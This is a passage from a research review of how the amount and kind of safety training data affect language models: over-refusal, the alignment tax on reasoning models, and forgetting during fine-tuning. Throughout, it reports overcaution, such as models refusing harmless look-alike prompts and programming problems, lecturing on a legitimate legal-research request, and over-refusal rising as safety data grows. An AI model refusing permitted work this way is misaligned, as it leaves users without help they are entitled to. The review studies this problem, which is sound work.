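Replacing half of the harmful prompts halved over-refusal and raised the rate of unsafe answers by 2.3 percentage points. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham had found a worse trade-off when they added more than three harmless prompts for every harmful one. The even split may explain part of the difference.

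Li and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping its composition the same. They used two collections of only safety examples, one with 19,000 and one with 26,000, and trained on either 2,400 random examples from a collection or all of it. In Llama 3.1 and a newer Qwen model, using the full collection instead of the smaller sample changed average over-refusal by no more than five points. The number of examples mattered much less than composition here, although over-refusal was already high with 2,400 examples.

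A third collection, WildJailbreak, contains both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. Going from 2,400 random examples to all 262,000, with both kinds growing in proportion, reduced Llama's unsafe answers from 17.7% to 10.7% and its over-refusal from 36.8% to 28.5%. These gains were small for a hundredfold increase in data, and in Qwen only over-refusal improved. The researchers' own balanced set of 2,400 examples did better overall in both models.

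### Small doses during ordinary fine-tuning

Safety data often makes up a tiny share of the mixture because the developer is training mainly for something else. Fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks can weaken its refusals, and a few safety examples may be enough to preserve them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (which also appeared as *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how to choose those examples. They added 50 to 1,000 examples from the Bianchi safety dataset to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture.

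Their behaviour-aware sampling keeps only refusals of harmful requests and spreads the selection across categories of harm. The first criterion removes the unnecessary refusals in the Bianchi dataset, such as a lecture explaining that robbery is illegal in reply to a request to research Kentucky's robbery laws.

The paper's headline result is a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with 0.05% more training data. The baseline, the same model trained on Alpaca without safety examples, had an average harm score of 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4 across its answers to 700 harmful prompts. A run with 100 selected examples scored 1.39, which matches the 41%, so the figure is a reduction in the average score, not in the share of harmful answers. The 0.05% appears to be an error, because 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, and even the smallest amount tested was 0.25%.

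That run was also a lucky one. With 150 examples the same method scored slightly worse, at 1.44. A method that the researchers repeated several times, which samples refusals evenly from each category, gives a steadier picture:

| Added examples | Relative to the Alpaca data | Harm score, random selection | Harm score, refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 |
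| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With random selection, the first 50 examples lowered the score by 0.21 and the next 50 by 0.32, while the last 500 lowered it by only 0.07. A power law predicts the steepest fall at the start, so it would not fit this slow beginning. Careful selection reduced the amount of data needed mostly when the dataset was small. About 200 random examples would have matched 150 selected ones, but by 500 examples the two methods performed nearly equally.

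Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal rose noticeably as they added safety examples, even when they used only refusals of harmful requests. The unnecessary refusals in the dataset therefore can't be the only cause. Safety examples never exceeded 5% of the mixture, so over-refusal can grow even when most of the data is general. However, the number and share of safety examples rose together, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

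### When more safety data makes a model less safe

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medicine and translation, and mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. Before fine-tuning, the models refused most or some harmful requests. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that the models answered unsafely after fine-tuning.

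| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets. With the number and share of safety examples both fixed, changing which Aegis examples were used moved Llama's rate from 4.3% to 53.7%. Adding random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. The researchers attribute this to noisy examples. In one example that DataRx ranked near the bottom, the response to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food discusses how to get a friend to eat one. A mixture with 1% safety data may therefore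 contain considerably less than 1% useful refusals.

DataRx looks for examples that correct something the model currently gets wrong. For a harmful prompt x, it calculates

score = R(x, dataset's answer) − R(x, model's own answer)

R measures how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for known refusals rather than known harmful answers, averaged over all layers. A high score means the dataset contains refusals where the model would comply. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues paired two groups of Aegis prompts with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on prompts the model had answered unsafely worked better than training on prompts it already refused. This offers one reason for diminishing returns, since a model learns from fewer of the remaining examples as it improves.

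They then varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced the number of unsafe answers, but adding more sometimes increased it again. With BeaverTails, safety worsened as the share grew, though selecting the data with DataRx reduced this effect. Over-refusal generally rose when unsafe answers fell.

The researchers suggest that the Aegis examples may have covered too few kinds of risk, causing the model to overfit to those kinds at larger doses. They did not test this. A direct test would compare narrow and broad selections of the same size at the higher doses. Chance variation between training runs may also explain the result, and the paper doesn't report repeating the runs.

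At the 1% dose, sampling Aegis refusals evenly across categories of harm lowered Qwen's rate to 5.7%, compared with 13.8% for random selection. But that method also keeps only refusals, so the gain may not come from balancing the categories. Pham and colleagues balanced the categories without that filter, which lowered the harm score from 1.48 to 1.32 with 150 examples but made no difference with 500. More data did not raise the score with or without balancing.

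## The cost of safety training to reasoning models

Adding 2,000 safety examples barely changed LLaMA 7B's multiple-choice scores in the Bianchi experiment. Safety training can reduce performance more in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers teach them to do this with RL or with SFT on worked solutions, and this training often weakens the model's existing refusals. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concluded that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable on safety as other models. Developers therefore add safety training afterwards, which can undo much of the gain in reasoning.

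### The alignment tax

Researchers were measuring such losses before reasoning models existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic used a long prompt to make models helpful, honest and harmless. It cost small models some accuracy and large ones almost none. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) reported a clearer loss: RL from human preferences lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation, although mixing pretraining text into the RL greatly reduced the drop. In 2023, Yong Lin and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after RL:

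θ = α·θ_after + (1 − α)·θ_before

Lowering α restores capability and gives up some alignment. This simple method gave the best trade-off of those they compared.

The tax itself is a subtraction:

T = C_after − C_before

C is the score on a capability test, so a negative T is a loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order, which makes losses positive, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of implementing a method as part of the tax. Comparing two methods makes sense only if they reach the same level of safety, because a method that leaves the model unchanged has no tax but also no benefit.

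### A thousand examples from two datasets

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety training degraded s1.1-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen 32B Instruct. They trained two versions of the model, each time updating all its weights with SFT over five passes through 1,000 safety examples from a different dataset. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, every answer to a harmful question has the same short thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. The other 1,000 examples came from the *SafeChain* dataset (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), whose answers include long reasoning about the request.

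The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
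| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered harm by 59.6 points and average accuracy by 30.9 points, a loss of 0.52 points of accuracy per point of harm removed. SafeChain lowered harm by 29.6 points and average accuracy by 7.1, a loss of 0.24 per point.

A developer can't assume these ratios are constant. Each comes from a single before-and-after comparison, which can't show whether removing the first points of harm lowers accuracy as much as removing the last. At 0.24 per point, reducing the SafeChain model's harmful answers from 30.8% to 0.8% would lower accuracy by another 7.2 points. But Huang and colleagues did not train such a model, and the remaining harmful answers may be the hardest to change. The ratios also depend on the test. They are 0.72 and 0.14 on MATH500 alone, but 0.45 and 0.34 on AIME24, which has only 30 problems.

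Results for two other reasoning models based on Qwen 32B Instruct vary even more. Each cell gives GPQA accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Before safety training | + DirectRefusal | + SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4% | 35.4 / 0.8% | 51.5 / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 50.7% | 40.4 / 6.3% | 54.5 / 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 29.5% | 34.8 / 1.2% | 41.4 / 30.5% |

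After training on SafeChain, LIMO32B lost eight points of accuracy and became no safer. DeepSeek32B lost one point of accuracy, but its rate of harmful answers fell by less than nine points. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost little accuracy because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so the text was close to what DeepSeek32B would write itself.

SafeChain harmed reasoning less than DirectRefusal, even though its examples are longer and training on it took 47% longer. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples throughout, so they did not test how the harm changes with the number of examples.

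### Varying the number of examples

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on 100, 300 or 600 DirectRefusal examples. Reasoning accuracy was 56.6% with 100 examples and 16.4% with 600. These figures appear to be for MATH500, on which the model scored 81.4% before safety training and 10.2% after training on 1,000 examples. If so, accuracy fell by about 25 points with 100 examples and by about 71 points with 1,000.

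The shape of the curve between those points is uncertain. In a second experiment, which seems to have used the same set-up, a model trained on 600 unmodified examples scored 29.0% instead of 16.4%. Even with the higher score, accuracy fell by nearly 28 points between 100 and 600 examples.

Far less data produced most of the safety gain. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Unlike DirectRefusal, the other two teach the model to assess each request before answering.

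| Dataset | Examples | Safe answers (average of three tests) | Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% |
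| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |

Ten examples achieved at least 83% of the full datasets' improvement in the three-test average. So with DirectRefusal, most of the safety gain comes from the first few examples, while accuracy keeps falling for hundreds more. A developer who stopped early might avoid much of the loss of accuracy, although the ten-example comparison covers only safety and over-refusal, not reasoning.

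A model trained on much more safety data can reason about as well as one trained on less. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two published 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on 1,000 safety examples and the other on 15,000. Their average reasoning scores were 58.9 and 58.3, while attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time against the first and 3.3% against the second. The datasets also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

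### Lost ability or misplaced refusals

Some of the accuracy may have been lost without any loss of ability, since a model that refuses a problem gets no marks even if it could have solved it. *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that models with all their weights trained on DirectRefusal often refuse to answer programming problems. Xie and colleagues found that their models kept repeating safety phrases from the training data. They believe this is why the models' answers to MATH500 problems had so little wording in common with the original model's.

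DirectRefusal may also teach models to stop reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues forced DeepSeek's R1-7B to leave its reasoning blank, without any further training, its share of safe answers to StrongReject, a set of 310 prohibited requests, rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. If training on a one-sentence thought has a similar effect, it would make the model both safer and worse at mathematics. But this can't fully explain the loss, because after training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored lower on all three reasoning tests than Qwen 32B Instruct, which had never had the reasoning training.

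*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning, but warns that this doesn't show reasoning is unaffected. Counting how many wrong answers are refusals or unusually short would help to separate errors caused by refusal from those caused by weaker reasoning. If most of the errors are refusals, adding ordinary mathematics problems to the safety data might fix them easily.

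### Why the SafeChain experiment showed no loss

Jiang and colleagues reported that training on SafeChain preserves reasoning. To build the dataset, they had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write five answers to each of 50,000 instructions, then used Llama Guard to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. They kept only the instructions with five safe answers and chose one answer at random for each, which left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they paired the same instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which don't include long reasoning.

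| Model and training data | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Safe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, none | 81.0 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 36.4% |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 79.5 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 49.7 | 39.6 | 53.4% |
| R1-7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 75.7 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 14.5 | 95.2% |
| R1-8B, none | 74.1 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 46.6% |
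| R1-8B, SafeChain | 74.1 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.5 | 62.3% |
| R1-8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 69.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 17.4 | 98.1% |

Across the six reasoning tests, SafeChain raised the average by 4.6 points in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. Much of this gain is doubtful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman point out that the standard software for HumanEval and MBPP, two programming tests, begins each answer with a sentence introducing the code. This makes a reasoning model skip its reasoning and stops a model that refuses too much from refusing. They suspect this explains the original models' strangely low scores. AIME24 is also unreliable because it has only 30 problems, so a gain of 26.6 points means eight more correct answers. On the other three tests, the average fell by 0.3 points in R1-7B and 1.1 in R1-8B.

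So SafeChain probably didn't improve these models' reasoning, but it did little damage. Huang and colleagues found a similar result for DeepSeek32B, which lost one point on GPQA. The disagreement is about whether this finding applies to other reasoning models, and their results for s1.1-32B and LIMO32B suggest that it doesn't. Even in the DeepSeek models, SafeChain left 38–47% of StrongReject answers unsafe.

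The GPT-3.5 answers made both models much safer but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. The instructions and the number of examples were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference.

### Training fewer weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to avoid the tax by changing how many weights the training could alter. Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in roughly 40 to 100 independent directions. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only a few, so most of these changes may be unnecessary. LoRA limits them by adding a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix W that it trains:

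W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

The rank r is the maximum number of directions in which W can change, and α sets the size of the change. The researchers mostly used a rank of 4.

The tests covered science, mathematics and programming. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best LoRA versions matched or slightly beat the original on three of the four tests and did slightly worse on GPQA. These LoRA versions were about three percentage points less safe than the fully fine-tuned models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning, but a small loss of reasoning ability remained. The researchers saved a version after each of ten training passes, and picking the best of these by test score makes LoRA look somewhat better than it would in practice.

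Reasoning generally got worse at higher ranks, although it differed little between ranks 1 and 8. The model was also less safe at rank 64 than at rank 4. In later experiments, changing a single direction in one set of matrices in the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers worked about as well as changing all the layers, or slightly worse.

To explain this, they analysed a simple linear model in which the old and new tasks use separate inputs. Full fine-tuning destroys the old skill there. With a high enough LoRA rank to learn the new task, the error on the old task is at most about

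C·Δ/d

C is the error of a model that has learned nothing about the old task, Δ is the number of surplus directions in the LoRA update, and d is roughly the number of directions that the old skill uses. Suppose safety needs one direction and the rank is 4, so Δ is 3. The error is then at most about 2.5% of C if d is 118.5, and 19% if d is 15.5.

The formula implies that LoRA protects complex skills better than simple ones. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without long reasoning, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and instruction following. This fits the theory, but the model was also much smaller than the others.

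A model trained with LoRA can also keep its reasoning ability because it learned nothing from the safety data. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory. The model's average reasoning score barely changed, from 57.8 to 58.0, but its scores on all three main safety tests did not change at all. Their learning rate was one-fifth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, which may have been too low for this data.

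### Rewriting the answers in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues' own method, distribution-grounded refinement, changes the data instead. Before training, they have the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, they keep the original text. They then fine-tune all the weights as usual. The table shows s1.1-7B's average reasoning accuracy and average share of safe answers, which started at 57.8% and 38.3%.

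| Dataset | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 99.5% | 48.7 / 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 98.4% | 44.1 / 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 98.4% | 42.3 / 98.4% |

R1-ACT is the fairest comparison because safety was the same with both versions. Rewriting recovered 21.2 of the 36.7 points the model had lost, so more than half of the loss was avoidable. In s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal reduced the loss from 21.4 points to 8.3, although safety was about three points lower.

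The experiment with 600 examples supports this result. As Xie and colleagues increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The dataset stayed the same size, so size alone cannot determine the tax.

They attribute the improvement to a closer match between the training text and the model's normal output. Rewriting also removes much of DirectRefusal's repetition, which could itself explain the large gain for that dataset. A control in which a different model rewrites the answers would test whether variety alone is enough.

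### Removing conflicts during reinforcement learning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used RL and tried to prevent safety updates from working against reasoning. At each step, they calculate two gradients, g_s and g_r, which are the directions for changing the weights to improve safety and reasoning respectively. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that opposes the reasoning update:

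g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s·g_r) / ‖g_r‖²]·g_r

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2), which drops the component that would harm reasoning and keeps the one that doesn't affect it. The correction protects reasoning only approximately and only for small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

The researchers also trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. They applied the method to DeepSeek reasoning models of several sizes and used more data for the larger ones.

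| Model size | Training examples | Average safety score | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1,000 | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 2,000 | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 3,000 | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.3 → 73.8 |

(The paper prints 65.80 as the 14-billion-parameter model's initial safety score, but its individual results average 60.8.)

Safety improved greatly with almost no change in average capability. Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated, but some losses remain. The 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The model also refused 22% of harmless prompts, up from under 5%, despite training meant to prevent such refusals. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, trained on 15,000 examples, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

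The gradient correction seems to have contributed only a little. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning problems, the drops were 2.5 and 3.6 points. Those problems could also have raised capability, which would hide some of the damage from safety training.

Safety training also lowered these models' scores less, so there was less of a loss to remove. Ordinary RL with a single safety reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by less than four points, and SFT on STAR-1 lowered it by four. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points. The tests and training settings differ, but the choice of starting model may matter as much as the method.

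### When safety scores disagree

A comparison at equal safety also depends on how researchers measure safety. Suppose a user asks how to forge a doctor's note, and the model explains the legal risks and how to get a real one. This response fails a test that counts refusals but passes one that checks for harmful content.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on models they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. After training on Alpaca instructions, the models generally complied with unsafe requests more often than they gave harmful answers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers became less common between the first and fifth training passes, while compliance with unsafe requests rose.

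Damage to capability can also distort a safety score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it began answering safety prompts with single letters. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Safety training could create the same problem if it left a model unable to write coherent answers.

Measured harmfulness also depends on the prompts, even with the same judge. After training on grade-school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer harmful answers on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly malicious BeaverTails prompts.

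For reasoning models, researchers must also decide whether to judge the reasoning or only the final answer. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek models gave a safe final answer after unsafe reasoning in 22.4% of responses to StrongReject. The choice of judge also matters. On a sample of reasoning models' responses, Llama Guard agreed with human labels 88.2% of the time, while a search for standard refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time.

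In Xie and colleagues' results, the apparent effect of dose depends on the test and the judge. On their three main tests, scored mostly with Llama Guard, STAR-1 was equally effective with 10 or 1,000 examples. On BeaverTails, scored with a different judge, the rate of harmful answers was 3.1% with 10 examples and 17.1% with 1,000. The model trained on 10 examples also refused more harmless prompts, so it may have scored better on BeaverTails partly because it refused more questions in general.

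## Forgetting as fine-tuning grows longer

The loss of reasoning after safety training is one case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses knowledge or skills it already had when it is trained on new data. The safety experiments tried only a few dataset sizes, but researchers working with other kinds of text have measured forgetting in much finer steps and fitted formulas to the results.

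### Why new training damages old skills

A language model's skills share weights, so some of the weights behind a polite refusal also help solve equations. Each fine-tuning step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples contain no equations, an update that makes the model worse at algebra doesn't raise the training error, and nothing in the data corrects the change.

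Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, use a standard approximation for the damage. Pretraining ends near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the slope is close to zero. Changing the weights by Δθ then raises that loss by about

½ · Δθᵀ H Δθ

H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving the weights along a flat direction barely raises the loss, while doubling the distance they move along a steep direction quadruples the increase. Forgetting therefore depends on both how far the weights move and in which direction.

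Forgetting also depends on the training text. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting in one step, proportional to the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) times the square root of the training loss. Text to which the model assigns low probability can therefore cause more forgetting per step than text resembling its own output. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that safety data rewritten in the model's own words weakened its reasoning less.

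A skill can also disappear from a model's output while the knowledge behind it remains. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in context until they had been trained for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate doubled the time it took them to stop using the rules and quadrupled the time it took them to lose the ability to interpret them. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. A short round of alignment training may therefore suppress skills more than it removes them.

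### A law for updates and trained weights

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. The training data was either OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or recent news articles. Each run made 260 updates with 32 new examples per update, or 8,320 in all.

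He measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's error in predicting, on Wikipedia text, the tokens the original model would have chosen. This comparison catches changes that accuracy can hide. After 200 updates on OpenOrca, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. Yet the model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions, so it had lost some correct answers and gained others.

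Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. For OpenOrca the line is

forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss

Lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 added about 0.17 to forgetting, compared with about 0.11 with the news articles. Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer who wants a given fine-tuning result can't avoid the forgetting by stopping early or by training a different number of weights.

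A second formula gives forgetting in terms of the number of trained parameters P and the number of updates N:

F(P, N) = S − C · [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

For OpenOrca, S is 0.986, C is 0.00347, a is 388,000 and b is 23.6. The exponents are α = 0.035, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69, and the exponents for the news data are similar. At rank 8, LoRA trains about 20 million parameters, so after 130 updates the two terms in the brackets are 0.871 and 0.779. Their sum raised to the power ρ is about 47, and forgetting is 0.986 − 0.00347 × 47, or about 0.82. The table gives other values calculated the same way.

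| Updates | Examples | Forgetting at rank 8 (20 million parameters) | Forgetting at rank 256 (640 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2,080 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 130 | 4,160 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 260 | 8,320 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

(The paper's appendix gives the 640 million figure for rank 8, but its count for rank 2,500 implies that it belongs to rank 256.)

Only differences between scores matter, because even the original model doesn't score zero. At rank 8, the first doubling of the data adds 0.07 and the second adds 0.05. Training 32 times as many parameters for 260 updates also adds about 0.05.

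The straight line predicted forgetting poorly outside the runs it was fitted to. When Kalajdzievski tried other methods, such as training only the top three layers, the line explained 19% of the variation in forgetting, while the formula with P and N explained 87%. Models trained with two of the methods forgot more than expected from their fine-tuning loss, so the amount of forgetting that comes with a given gain depends on the method.

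Fine-tuning also weakened safety behaviour. Kalajdzievski gave the models 50 harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer. The original model refused 32. The rank-8 models, which had forgotten the least, refused 24 after training on news and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

### A law that includes replay

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* covers more models and domains. The researchers pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of twelve domains. Pretraining text made up between 0% and 5% of the fine-tuning mixture. They took their measurements where the error on held-out text from the target domain was lowest, before overfitting set in. Across 1,500 runs, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning followed

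L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

Here D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N is the model's size and p is the share of pretraining text. The constants differ by domain. The exponent β ranges from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for a collection of old books, so doubling the data raises the middle term by 7% to 39%. With more data, the model trains longer before it overfits, and it drifts further from its starting point.

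For scientific papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. These constants imply the following rises in pretraining loss.

| Model size | Fine-tuning tokens | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 300,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 41 million | 30 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 300,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1.27 billion | 30 million | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In this domain, replaying 1% of pretraining text offsets a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. About 0.06 of each rise is the constant E, which replay can't remove. The researchers attribute E to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with, which undoes some of the benefit of the final low-learning-rate steps.

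They conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting and barely harms performance on the target domain, but their formula shows that the benefit varies by domain. Replay at 1% divides the middle term by about 2 for Wikipedia, 4 for scientific papers and 28 for mathematics problems, which differ most from the pretraining text. One run needed only about 600,000 pretraining tokens to reach its best point.

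On average, the formula's error is 0.49% of the pretraining loss. This percentage is small partly because most of that loss was there before fine-tuning, and the formula takes it as given. Constants fitted to runs with up to 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens predicted the larger runs with an average error of 0.83%, which is a stronger result.

All of these models were pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter. Developers train many small models for far longer, which may leave less room for new material. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models* with a model of 6 million parameters. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, the model could improve its Spanish without losing English, as long as training penalised changes to its old predictions. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it lost some English with every gain in Spanish. The 1% rule may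 therefore be too optimistic for heavily trained small models.

### Replay without the original data

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model seldom have its pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues had the model generate a substitute. They prompted a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced plausible articles and computer code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. During this training, they penalised changes from its original predictions on the self-written text, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). This almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

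Pretraining text from Olmo 3, another developer's model, worked equally well with the same penalty. But ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was then learning a second new kind of text instead of preserving its old predictions.

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a working system that uses replay. Jupiter-N's developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public, and mixed some of that data with new answers from the unmodified model. General chat data in a safety mixture can also serve as replay.

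### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers call RL's training data on-policy because the model being trained writes the answers itself. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared SFT and RL on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts and the same starting model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best versions of each method at equal scores on the new task. RL barely lowered the scores on six older tests. SFT lowered them substantially, and in mathematics even small gains on the new task came with large drops on the older tests.

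Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the new prompts. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. RL raises the probability of correct answers the model already sometimes gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. SFT can move the model towards answers it would hardly ever give. In the image task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm.

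In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained every model for two passes and included two safety tests among their measures of old skills. Removing RL's explicit penalty on drifting from the original model mostly made no difference. SFT on answers the original model had generated in advance still caused more forgetting than RL, but generating fresh answers before each pass greatly reduced the forgetting.

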